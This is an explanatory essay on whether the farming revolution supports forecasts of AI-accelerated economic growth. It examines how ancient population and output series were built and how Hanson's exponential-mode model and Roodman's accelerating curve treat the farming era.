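# The Farming Revolution as a Precedent in Forecasts of AI-Driven Economic Growth

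## Measuring world growth across the foraging, farming and industrial eras

The farming revolution, or Neolithic Revolution, was the change from living on wild plants and animals to growing crops and keeping herds. It began about 12,000 years ago and took thousands of years to reach most of the world. Some economists and forecasters who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up economic growth treat the farming and industrial revolutions as precedents.

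Forecasters who use the Farming Revolution as a precedent argue that world output doubled very slowly while people lived by foraging, faster once many of them farmed, and faster still with industry. Because the growth rate has changed greatly before, they argue, AI might change it again.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) begins by comparing the usual forecast of economic growth with the historical record. David Roodman wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety among other causes. Recent trends suggest that the world economy will grow by 2.5% a year or less. Population growth will slow by 2100 even on the United Nations' high projection. Income per person in the United States has risen by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and the faster growth of poorer countries looks like catching up, which eventually ends.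 But hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and a forecaster who relied on steady trends just before one of them would have missed it.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised the same possibility two decades earlier in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He asked whether an economy that had already shifted to much faster growth several times might do so again, and he pointed to predictions that computers would replace most human labour.

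Farming matters to the argument because it adds a second case of accelerating growth. The industrial acceleration alone could be a fluke. Together, the two are the beginning of a pattern, though two cases are still very few. Linking the pattern to AI requires a separate claim. Roodman suggests that people may build machines that outdo the brain at making and carrying out plans, much as engines outdid muscle.

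### Growth rates and doubling times

Very slow growth is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double, which is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. World population grew by an estimated 0.04% a year on average between 10,000 BCE and 1700, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). At that rate, population doubles in a little over 1,700 years, so it doubled just under seven times in those 11,700 years. At 3% a year, the doubling time is about 23 years, and the same total growth would take about 160 years.

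The numbers for foragers are much less reliable. Roodman's longest series gives a world population of 1 million in 300,000 BCE, a figure that the ecologist Edward Deevey proposed in 1960, and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. At that rate, the population doubled about once every 145,000 years. Roodman warns that figures from before 10,000 BCE are especially uncertain, and he prefers to begin his analysis at that date. The choice is sensible, but farming began at about the same time, so the shorter series contains almost nothing of the slower era before it, and any estimate of the first acceleration has to rely on the least reliable numbers in the record.

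The 0.04% is also only an average. *The lost millennium*, an online essay, estimates growth for each thousand years. Its figures rise from about 0.037% a year between 6000 and 5000 BCE to 0.075% in the last millennium BCE, then fall to 0.033% between 1 and 1000 CE. The corresponding doubling times are roughly 1,900, 930 and 2,100 years.

When growth is slow, small differences in the rate make large differences in doubling time, so any single figure should be treated with care. According to the opening of a July 2025 Economist feature on whether AI could make growth explode, quoted on the blog Outside the Beltway, world output grew by 0.1% a year over the 17 centuries before 1700, a rate at which doubling takes "nearly a millennium", and then by 0.5% a year until 1820. Doubling takes about 700 years at exactly 0.1%, but about 1,000 years at 0.07%, which also rounds to 0.1%.

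Recent doublings have been much faster. World population took nearly seven centuries to grow from 250 million to 500 million, reaching that level in the mid-16th century. It grew from 2.5 billion to 5 billion in the 37 years after 1950. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

### Why population can stand in for output

Gross world product, or GWP, is the total output of all people in a year. Nobody recorded it in antiquity, so for early dates researchers estimate the population and multiply it by an assumed income per person. In a plain-language account of his work for Open Philanthropy, Roodman derives the first entry, for 10,000 BCE, from just two numbers. He multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year each, in 1990 prices, to get $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

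The method relies on a theory about life before industry, named after the English clergyman Thomas Malthus. If farmers find a better crop, food becomes more plentiful and more children survive. A generation or two later, more people share the same land, and each has about as much as their grandparents had. Under such Malthusian conditions, extra output raises population rather than income per person, so population tracks output.

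England's unusually good records show the Malthusian mechanism both raising and holding down income per person. According to Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020), the Black Death cut the country's population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in the three years after 1348. The survivors gave up the poorest land and worked the best, and average income rose from about £800 a year to nearly £1,200 by the end of the century. Between 1450 and 1650 the English economy more than doubled, but so did the population, and income per person did not rise. Population and income per person began to grow together only from about 1685.

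Evidence from one country cannot show that Malthusian theory holds worldwide. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the theory by comparing countries before industrialization. Countries with more productive land or more advanced technology had denser populations, as the theory predicts, but the effects on living standards were statistically insignificant.

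Income per person was not strictly fixed, as the English gains after the plague show, but over the long record such changes seem to matter little next to population growth. In Roodman's series, average world income is $400 in 10,000 BCE and, following Maddison, $566 in 1500. That is half a doubling in more than eleven thousand years, during which population doubled nearly seven times. This comparison is somewhat circular because the $400 is assumed, not measured. But even if ancient foragers had lived on half as much, population would still account for most of the rise in output.

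Claims about economic growth in the farming era therefore rest mostly on population estimates, and if those are wrong, the output estimates are wrong too.

After about 1800, population and output no longer grow at similar rates. Families in most of the world now have fewer children while incomes rise, and population growth has fallen from a peak of 2.2% a year in the early 1960s to 0.9% in 2023, according to Our World in Data. Output growth has slowed much less. The choice of measure therefore partly determines the conclusion. The long acceleration in population growth ended two generations ago, and United Nations projections imply that the doubling time will return to about a century by the 2080s, whereas the most recent doubling of output took 19 years. Both Hanson and Roodman use output for recent times, Roodman because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. This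 choice is defensible, but it means that their series mostly reflect population in the earliest periods and something quite different in the most recent ones.

### When farming began

Farming has no single starting date. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, date the first domestication of plants and animals for food to 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, or about 10,000 to 9000 BCE, as the last ice age ended. They count at least 11 regions where people domesticated species independently, in two main periods, one ending about 9,000 years ago and the other lasting from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Even in one place the change was slow. Wheat, barley and rice took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to fully evolve seeds that stay on the stalk until harvest, the trait that marks a domestic cereal, and people cultivated wild forms for centuries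 before that. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, add that many societies managed wild species or mixed farming with foraging, so it is often hard to draw a sharp line between the two ways of life. Farming took even longer to spread. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (ArchaeoGLOBE Project, 2019) draws on 255 archaeologists' descriptions of past land use in 146 regions covering every continent except Antarctica. They reported that 10,000 years ago people farmed only in parts of Southwest Asia. By 6,000 years ago, 42% of the regions had at least a little shifting cultivation, in which farmers move from plot to plot. By 3,000 years ago it was common, meaning that it covered at least 1% of the land, in 75 regions. A world growth rate for most of this time therefore averages over farmers, foragers and people who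 did both.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Doubling times can shorten from era to era in two ways, and telling them apart requires a strict definition of "exponential". Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. The rate can be low, although people often use the word to mean "very fast". A population that grows by 0.04% a year for ten thousand years is growing exponentially. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the one before.

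The table compares two imaginary economies that both take a century to double for the first time. In the superexponential one, the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size.

| Size of the economy | Years needed, exponential | Years needed, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 |
| From 2 to 4 | 100 | 50 |
| From 4 to 8 | 100 | 25 |
| From 8 to 16 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Total | 400 | 187.5 |

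The total in the right-hand column never reaches 200 years, no matter how many rows are added. Taken literally, this means the second economy becomes infinitely large at 200 years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In both economies, the growth rate is proportional to size raised to some power *B*, which is zero in the middle column and one in the right-hand column. Growth accelerates whenever *B* is above zero.

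Roodman uses technology to explain why a bigger economy would grow faster. His toy economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double everything. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest. Every input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit throughout, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is exponential growth. The acceleration comes entirely from reinvesting output in technology, and it is strong because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or a field.

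World output has not grown at a constant rate since farming began. In 1990 prices, it rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. At a constant rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the latest took 19. The growth rate could have risen in a few jumps or continuously, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

On the first reading, which is Hanson's, history is a sequence of growth modes (hunting, then farming, then industry), each a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The start of farming is therefore one of a few past transitions from a slower mode to a faster one, and a forecaster can use it to guess when the next transition will come and how large it will be.

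Roodman develops the second reading, in which growth follows a single accelerating curve and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are "gentle ripples" on it. On this view, growth in the farming era is one example of a general tendency for larger economies to grow faster, and a forecaster extends the curve instead of expecting another jump.

If the farming era was a separate growth mode, the growth rate should have stayed roughly constant between the spread of farming and the rise of industry, apart from plagues and other shocks. If it was part of one curve, the rate should have risen slowly as the population grew.

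## How estimates of ancient population and output are made

To tell whether growth in the farming era was steady or slowly rising, researchers need population figures for many dates between the spread of farming and the rise of industry. Most of the available figures come from two works. For dates before 10,000 BCE, economists mostly use three numbers that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. For later dates, they mostly use a 1978 reference book. No census covered the whole world at any of these dates, and for most of them no census covered even one country.

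### Estimating the number of foragers

The standard method, as the French demographic institute INED describes it, is to multiply the area that prehistoric people occupied by the population density of a recent people with a similar culture, environment and climate. According to Roodman, Deevey arrived at a figure of 1 million people in 300,000 BCE by multiplying a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Deevey's other two early figures are 125,000 people in 1 million BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE.

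In *Atlas of World Population History*, McEvedy and Jones (1978) estimated the population of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, from the density of gorillas, which is about one per square kilometre. They assumed a tenth of that density for *Homo erectus* because early humans ate meat as well as plants. Meat-eaters are scarcer than plant-eaters because most of the energy is lost at each step up the food chain. McEvedy and Jones took the species' range to be 68 million square kilometres, assumed that a quarter of this was habitable, and arrived at 1.7 million people. In support, they pointed to similar densities among Aboriginal Australians in modern times.

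McEvedy and Jones kept their assumed population density the same for modern humans. By 10,000 BCE people had spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory, and the climate had improved. They concluded that the population was "rather more than double" its level in 100,000 BCE and was approaching 4 million. Nearly every estimate of growth in the farming era starts from that number.

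This method largely determines in advance how fast forager populations grew. If density is fixed, population can grow only when people occupy more land, and there were few empty continents. McEvedy and Jones attribute almost all population growth before 10,000 BCE to people spreading into new territory. Forager populations may well have grown slowly, but this is close to an assumption in the atlas, so a researcher cannot use it to rule out the possibility that better tools let foragers live more densely.

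Hanson distrusted Deevey's numbers, which he called "forty year old speculations", and replaced them with two newer estimates. The first, a population of about 10,000 in 2 million BCE, came from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues. (Roodman, who cites a later version of Hanson's paper, gives 20,000.) The second, half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, came from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, and Hanson entered it at 750,000 BCE.

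Roodman doubts that either number is an improvement. Hawks and colleagues inferred theirs from the genes of living people, which carry information only about people who left descendants. Everyone now alive may descend from ten thousand people who lived alongside many others whose lines died out. The genetic figure is therefore the size of a breeding population and could be far below the total population.

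Weiss's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BCE doesn't match the figures used to calculate it. Like Deevey, Weiss multiplied an area by a density, but 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre gives about 9.7 million people, roughly nineteen times the reported total. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The error might be in the density rather than the total, since half a million people on that much land comes to 0.014 per square kilometre, close to Deevey's figure. If the density is right, there were more than twice as many people in 750,000 BCE as McEvedy and Jones estimate for 10,000 BCE, which would mean that the forager population shrank between those dates.

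Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because nobody had obviously improved on them. This is a weak reason to prefer them, and other guesses are easy to find. INED puts the population of *Homo erectus* and its close relative *Homo ergaster* at 500,000 to 700,000, less than half of what McEvedy and Jones estimated for *Homo erectus* alone.

### The first nine thousand years of farming

The evidence is better for more recent dates. Roodman notes in his account for Open Philanthropy that ancient China and Rome conducted censuses, and McEvedy and Jones drew a graph for each country from 400 BCE onward. They give much less for the millennia before that.

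The economist Michael Kremer built the population series that most later authors have used. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he took figures from Deevey for dates before 10,000 BCE and from McEvedy and Jones for dates from 10,000 BCE to 1900. He chose McEvedy and Jones because their work was the most recent and covered the most dates, at regular intervals. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which argues against a single accelerating trend, Garfinkel tried to trace the early figures to their source. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

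In the last part of the atlas, McEvedy and Jones write that world population grew slowly until 5000 BCE. It then grew by nearly 50% in the next thousand years and by roughly 100% in each of the next three millennia. Around 1000 BCE the doubling time fell from 1,000 years to 500, and the total passed 100 million in 500 BCE. Kremer's table follows the same course, with 5 million people in 5000 BCE, 7 million in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000 BCE, 27 million in 2000 BCE, 50 million in 1000 BCE and 100 million in 500 BCE.

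McEvedy and Jones attach the words "according to us" to these growth rates. They consider the details disputable but the overall picture secure. Other estimates in the atlas give the paragraph some support. They put Europe's population at over 2 million by 3000 BCE, 5 million by 2000 BCE and 10 million by 1000 BCE. But those figures also depend heavily on typical densities. McEvedy and Jones write that European foragers rarely reached 0.1 people per square kilometre, while the first farmers ordinarily lived at a density of 1.

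The people who made these estimates thought growth was slow before 5000 BCE and fast afterwards because farming had previously covered too little land to affect the world total. This is a reasonable inference from the spread of farming, but it makes the figures a poor test of whether farming sped up growth, because the estimators already believed that it did.

Another difficulty arises where Kremer's table switches between the two sources. It lists 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE, from Deevey, and 4 million in 10,000 BCE, from McEvedy and Jones, which implies growth of 0.0012% a year. Yet the growth rate printed beside them is 0.0031%, because Kremer calculated it from Deevey's own figure for 10,000 BCE, which must have been about 5.3 million. This was reasonable, because if one author's estimates are always higher than another's, switching between them creates growth or decline that never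 happened. But the choice shortens the doubling time just before farming from 58,000 years to 22,000. And if Deevey's 5.3 million is right for 10,000 BCE and McEvedy and Jones's 5 million is right for 5000 BCE, world population fell slightly during the first five thousand years of farming.

### From population to output

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), J. Bradford De Long, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used Kremer's population figures to estimate world output through history. He needed an average income for each date, but Angus Maddison's estimates then went back only to 1820. De Long noticed that from the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 prices.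 He used this relationship to infer ancient incomes from the population growth rates of the time.

His published figures imply an income of about $340 a year when population is not growing. Averaging the neighbouring periods, as he did, gives population growth of about 0.055% a year around 1 CE. Multiplying 0.055 by $1,165 gives $64, and adding this to $340 gives the $404 in his table.

De Long's justification is Malthusian. In a fuller version of the paper, which the research organisation Equitable Growth published in 2014, he writes that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". A population with plenty of food can double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. But world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have had barely enough food to keep their numbers from falling.

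The general argument is strong, but it does not show that a formula from the 19th century gives the right income for 3000 BCE. Roodman objects that De Long measured the relationship while the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions, then applied it to an age when those conditions prevailed. De Long also matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next 50 years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. Some of the incomes he used were interpolated guesses. When he smoothed the ancient growth rates, he gave the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE as much weight as the 186 years that followed.

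Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates, which can be used to test De Long's rule. He estimated that average income fell from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 in 1500. De Long's rule gives $404, $494 and $512 for the same years. If Maddison was right, the rule put most of the growth in the wrong period.

The heights of ancient skeletons raise another doubt about these estimates. In the 2014 version of the paper, De Long reports that men in the farming era averaged about 63 inches, against 69 inches for men just before farming, and he treats short stature as a sign of poverty. Yet under his rule, foragers come out slightly poorer than farmers because their numbers grew more slowly. If foragers were better fed, total output rose less than population did when farming spread.

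None of this changes the long-run trend much, because population accounts for most of the growth in output before 1500. A more serious limitation is that De Long calculated income per person from population growth and then multiplied it by population, so an error in the population figures affects the output estimate twice.

Roodman rejected the rule and used Maddison's incomes for 1 CE, 1000 and from 1500 onward, and $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For dates in between, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. He acknowledges that this assumption can be wrong in the short run. In his series, average income drops from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think income rose in Europe after the Black Death.

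De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. Most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, and standard measures ignore the benefit of new kinds of goods. He therefore multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment shortens the doubling time of output between 1800 and 2000 from about 34 years to about 25. Hanson used the adjusted series, while the research group AI Impacts used the unadjusted one in *Historical economic growth trends*. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because the quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody can say by how much. Because the adjustment begins in 1800, it makes the industrial acceleration look larger compared with the one at the start of farming.

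### Why agreement between the series proves little

Roodman reports that different authors' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% where they cover the same dates. De Long thought it would not have mattered whose estimates he used, but he warned that agreement does not make the estimates right.

The estimates are similar largely because researchers used one another's work. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, examined six datasets and described the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Researchers typically made small changes to earlier figures, which had been adapted from even older ones. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates from decades before, especially some from 1948. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps. Jean-Noël Biraben, whose figures later researchers copied, said he had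 collected published numbers for each country, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in Colin Clark's series, also well known, on a scale from A to D. Most received a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a rate of growth and had no specific data for that place or time.

HYDE is a database of past population and land use that climate researchers use. It gives estimates by place at regular intervals from 10,000 BCE. Newberry found it essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, apart from United Nations figures for recent decades and some local estimates that Newberry could not trace. Newberry still rates it the most accurate series for the years since 5000 BCE, mainly because of those recent figures. Roodman did not use its population numbers because its makers appear to have filled in figures for some dates and places by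 interpolation. Interpolated figures are harmful in a study of growth because they look like extra observations but only repeat the interpolator's assumptions.

The main series used in arguments about long-run growth have the following sources.

| Series | Population before 10,000 BCE | Population from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE | Income per person before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey | McEvedy and Jones | None |
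| De Long | Deevey, through Kremer | McEvedy and Jones, through Kremer | Inferred from population growth |
| Hanson | Hawks and colleagues; Weiss | McEvedy and Jones, through De Long | De Long's |
| Roodman | Deevey | McEvedy and Jones | $400, then Maddison's |
| HYDE | None | Mostly McEvedy and Jones | None |

Other authors also reuse earlier estimates. The economist Charles Jones took the population data for *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) from Kremer. AI Impacts took its data from De Long and said it had not analysed the estimates in depth. If the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE is wrong, all of these works share the error, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the figure.

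Kremer repeated his main test with figures from Deevey, Clark and Durand, and each time found that larger populations grew faster. This shows that his result does not depend on the particular numbers McEvedy and Jones chose. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the result is true, because authors who share sources and beliefs about the past are likely to share mistakes.

HYDE gives uncertainty ranges for its estimates of ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE, but does not state the probability that the true values lie within these ranges. The ranges for ancient dates are far wider than the 30% by which published estimates usually differ, as one would expect if researchers had copied from one another. Roodman used the ranges to give the most ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

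McEvedy and Jones were hardly more confident. They thought a careful estimate for the classical or early medieval period was usually "fairly certain within an order of magnitude", or to within a factor of ten. They wrote that they had not "just pulled figures out of the sky", or at least "not often". In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane concludes that the population figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses.

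Errors this large can hide the pattern that matters most for choosing between steady and accelerating growth. In Roodman's series, world population rises from 168 million in 1 CE to 265 million in 1000, but the 75% band around the first figure runs from 42 million to 294 million. Population grew more than sixfold over the millennium if the true starting figure was at the bottom of that range, and did not grow if it was near the top.

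### How doubling times depend on the dates chosen

The number of doublings between two dates is the base-2 logarithm of the later population divided by the earlier one. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population rose from 4 million to 168 million, a factor of 42, which is 5.39 doublings. Ten thousand years divided by 5.39 is about 1,850 years per doubling. The same calculation for other pairs of dates in Roodman's series gives these results:

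| Period | Population (millions) | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10,000 BCE | 0.125 to 4 | 5.00 | 198,000 |
| 25,000 to 10,000 BCE | 3.34 to 4 | 0.26 | 58,000 |
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.32 | 15,500 |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 5 to 168 | 5.07 | 990 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 to 168 | 5.39 | 1,850 |

The doubling time for farming is about 1,850 years if the farming era begins when people first domesticated plants, and about 990 years if it begins in 5000 BCE, when more people lived by farming. Both starting dates are defensible. The comparison with foraging varies much more. In the same series, growth appears 200 times faster under farming if we compare the first row with the fourth, but less than four times faster if we compare the 15,000 years before 10,000 BCE with the 5,000 years after it.

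Different population estimates also change the doubling time. Kremer mentions that some authors put the population in 10,000 BCE at 10 million instead of 4 million, which makes the doubling time from then to 1 CE about 2,450 years. The HYDE bands for 10,000 BCE run from zero to 8 million people. If the population grew from 8 million then to 42 million in 1 CE, it doubled about every 4,200 years. If it started near zero, the doubling time could be almost any shorter period.

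The figure for 5000 BCE is especially important because it divides slow early growth from fast later growth. De Long noted that Kenneth Blaxter put the population at that date at around 40 million, about eight times other estimates. If Blaxter was right, population doubled every 1,500 years between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and every 2,400 years from then to 1 CE. Growth would have jumped as soon as farming began and slowed afterwards. Blaxter's lone estimate is no more credible for disagreeing with the others, but they mostly repeat one another, so their number is only weak evidence against it.

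The population doubling time of 198,000 years for foragers depends on Deevey's guess that 125,000 people lived in 1 million BCE. If the population was half a million, as Weiss reported for about that time, the doubling time would be 330,000 years. With the 1.7 million that McEvedy and Jones calculated for *Homo erectus*, it would be about 800,000 years. With the 9.65 million that Weiss's own area and density imply, the population would have fallen, so there would be no doubling time.

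Arithmetic sets a firm limit on average population growth among foragers. A population that started with a single couple would need only about 21 doublings to reach 4 million, or one every 47,000 years over 990,000 years. If there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, average growth over the whole period cannot have been faster than that, whatever the starting number. It was therefore much slower than growth between 5000 BCE and 1 CE on any of the estimates above. The limit barely constrains growth over shorter periods. Foragers could have multiplied quickly for a few thousand years and then died back, and they could have been growing faster than usual in the millennia just before farming began.

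## Hanson's model of hunting, farming and industry as growth modes

Historians had often described the past as a series of eras, each with its own pace of growth, and several authors had drawn exponential curves beside population data. But as far as Hanson knew when he wrote *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, nobody had formally fitted a sequence of exponentials to the historical record. Hanson was the first to study output instead of population over such a long period, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his own work from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

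Hanson revised the paper several times between 1998 and December 2000, and figures from different versions still circulate. Unless another date is given, the figures below come from the 3 May 2000 version.

### The data and the sum of four exponentials

The series has 54 data points between 2 million BCE and 2000 CE. It is De Long's output series with two newer population estimates in place of Deevey's three. Hanson measures output as the number of people it could support at subsistence, so output for early dates is close to the population.

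Only two of the 54 data points lie before 10,000 BCE. Population rises from 10,000 in 2 million BCE to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, which is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years, as in Hanson's table. Growth at that rate would have brought the population to about 430,000 by 750,000 BCE, close to Hanson's figure of half a million. The evidence that hunters' numbers grew at a steady rate for two million years is therefore a single point, the one for 750,000 BCE, which falls near a line between the other two. Hawks and colleagues, who supplied the earliest number, said only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period.

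Hanson first modelled world output as a sum of four terms, each growing at its own constant rate. He chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared differences between the logarithms of the model's output and the data. Using logarithms makes a 50% error count equally for an economy of 5 million people and one of 5 billion.

| Mode (sum of exponentials, May 2000) | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest term | Speed relative to the mode before | Doublings of output |
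|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million | 550 million BCE | | about 16 |
| Hunters | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 | 4700 BCE | 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 4 times | over 6.3 |

The last column compares output at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. Farming's 7.5 doublings mean that by 1730 the world produced about 180 times as much as hunting alone would have.

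The top row tracks the size of the largest animal brain rather than an economy, and it is not part of the fit. Hanson took it from a study of fossils by Dale Russell, in which the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Since brain size in that comparison scales with body mass to the power of two-thirds, the two rates combine into a doubling of the largest brain every 34 million years. Hanson included the row because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. He conceded that brain size does not translate directly into output. The row still affects the argument somewhat, because it adds another case of one mode growing about 150 times faster than its predecessor. But a researcher could measure the growth of many other biological quantities,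 and another choice would give a different ratio.

### How a small, fast-growing sector takes over

In a sum of exponentials, each term grows at a constant rate. The hunting term doubles every 230,000 years and the farming term every 860 years. The growth rate of the whole is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output, so it rises as farming's share grows.

In the table below, a hunting economy starts at 1,000 units and a farming economy at one unit, and each grows at the rate in Hanson's fit. Each row is 1,720 years after the previous one, long enough for the farming economy to double twice.

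| Years elapsed | Hunting | Farming | Farming's share | Total growth per year | Doubling time of the total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0004% | 182,000 |
| 1,720 | 1,005 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.0006% | 112,000 |
| 3,440 | 1,010 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.0016% | 45,000 |
| 5,160 | 1,016 | 64 | 5.9% | 0.0051% | 13,700 |
| 6,880 | 1,021 | 256 | 20% | 0.016% | 4,200 |
| 8,600 | 1,026 | 1,024 | 50% | 0.040% | 1,700 |
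| 10,320 | 1,032 | 4,096 | 80% | 0.064% | 1,080 |
| 12,040 | 1,037 | 16,384 | 94% | 0.076% | 910 |

In the first 5,160 years the farming sector grows 64-fold, yet the whole economy grows by only 8%. Total growth reaches half of farming's rate only when farming makes up half of the economy. After that, the changeover is nearly complete within four more doublings of the farming sector.

Growth starts to rise above the hunting rate much earlier. When farming is only 1.6% of output, total output is already growing five times as fast as hunting alone. But at that rate, total output would take a thousand years to grow by 1.6%, a change too small to detect in any estimate of ancient population.

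The arithmetic explains how farming could begin around 10,000 BCE but not affect world growth until around 5000 BCE, without anything new having to happen at the later date. It also explains why Hanson's fit gives farming a doubling time of 860 years, when world population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The longer figure is an average that includes several millennia when most people were not farmers.

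Hanson found some support for this picture in Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs and Steel*. Populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before 5000 BCE, as the picture predicts for a small sector.

### The 58-year mode

Hanson reports that the fit is visibly much worse with three terms than with four. The additional term is a mode that doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, but it has no recognized name. Hanson explains that it corresponds to nothing in particular and is needed because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of the two modes allows. In such a sum, the two growth rates fix the pace of the switch from one mode to the next.

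If the 58-year term is a real mode, the sequence looks irregular, because farming grew about 270 times faster than hunting, the 58-year mode 15 times faster than farming, and industry only four times faster than the 58-year mode. The paper is known for a pattern in which every mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before, but this pattern appears only when Hanson removes the 58-year term and lets the speed of each transition vary.

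### Joining the modes with the CES form

To vary the speed, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If *x* is the old mode and *y* is the new one, output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number *a* is the CES power. Its effect is easiest to see when both modes stand at 100.

When *a* is 1, the formula is ordinary addition and output is 200. The two modes exist side by side without affecting each other.

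When *a* is very large, output is 100, because only the larger of the two modes counts. All output comes from the old mode until the new one overtakes it, and then the growth rate jumps instantly.

When *a* is between those extremes, output is between 100 and 200. For example, output is 133 when *a* is 2.4. The modes are substitutes because they interfere with each other.

When *a* is between 0 and 1, output is more than 200, so each mode makes the other more productive and they are complements. As *a* approaches 0, the transition becomes endlessly slow, output becomes proportional to the square root of *x* times *y*, and the growth rate settles at the average of the two rates. Hanson describes *a* = 0 as simple multiplication, *x* times *y*, in which the growth rates add, but the formula is undefined at zero. This error does not affect the fit, which never uses a power of exactly zero.

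For any other power, total growth is still a weighted average of the two rates, but the weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a). The next table shows that weight at different stages of a transition for the three relevant powers.

| Size of new mode relative to old | Weight at a = 2.4 | Weight at a = 1 | Weight at a = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 0.1% | 6% | 44% |
| One quarter | 3% | 20% | 47% |
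| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 97% | 80% | 53% |
| 16 times | 99.9% | 94% | 56% |

At 2.4, the new mode has little effect on growth until it is nearly as large as the old one, and then it becomes dominant almost at once. The change is more gradual at 0.094, where the new mode contributes heavily while it is still small and the old mode still affects growth when the new one is many times larger.

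With this form Hanson needed only three exponentials.

| Mode (CES form, May 2000) | Doubling time (years) | Became the larger | Speed relative to the mode before | Doublings of output | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million | 550 million BCE | | 16 | |
| Hunters | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 8.9 | |
| Farmers | 909 | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 140 times | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

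### Farming as a substitute for hunting

Hanson reads the power of 2.4 as a sign that farming mostly replaced hunting and did little to help it. He argues that this makes sense because the two ways of life competed for the same land and labour. A valley planted with wheat is no longer a hunting ground, and people who weed and harvest have less time to hunt.

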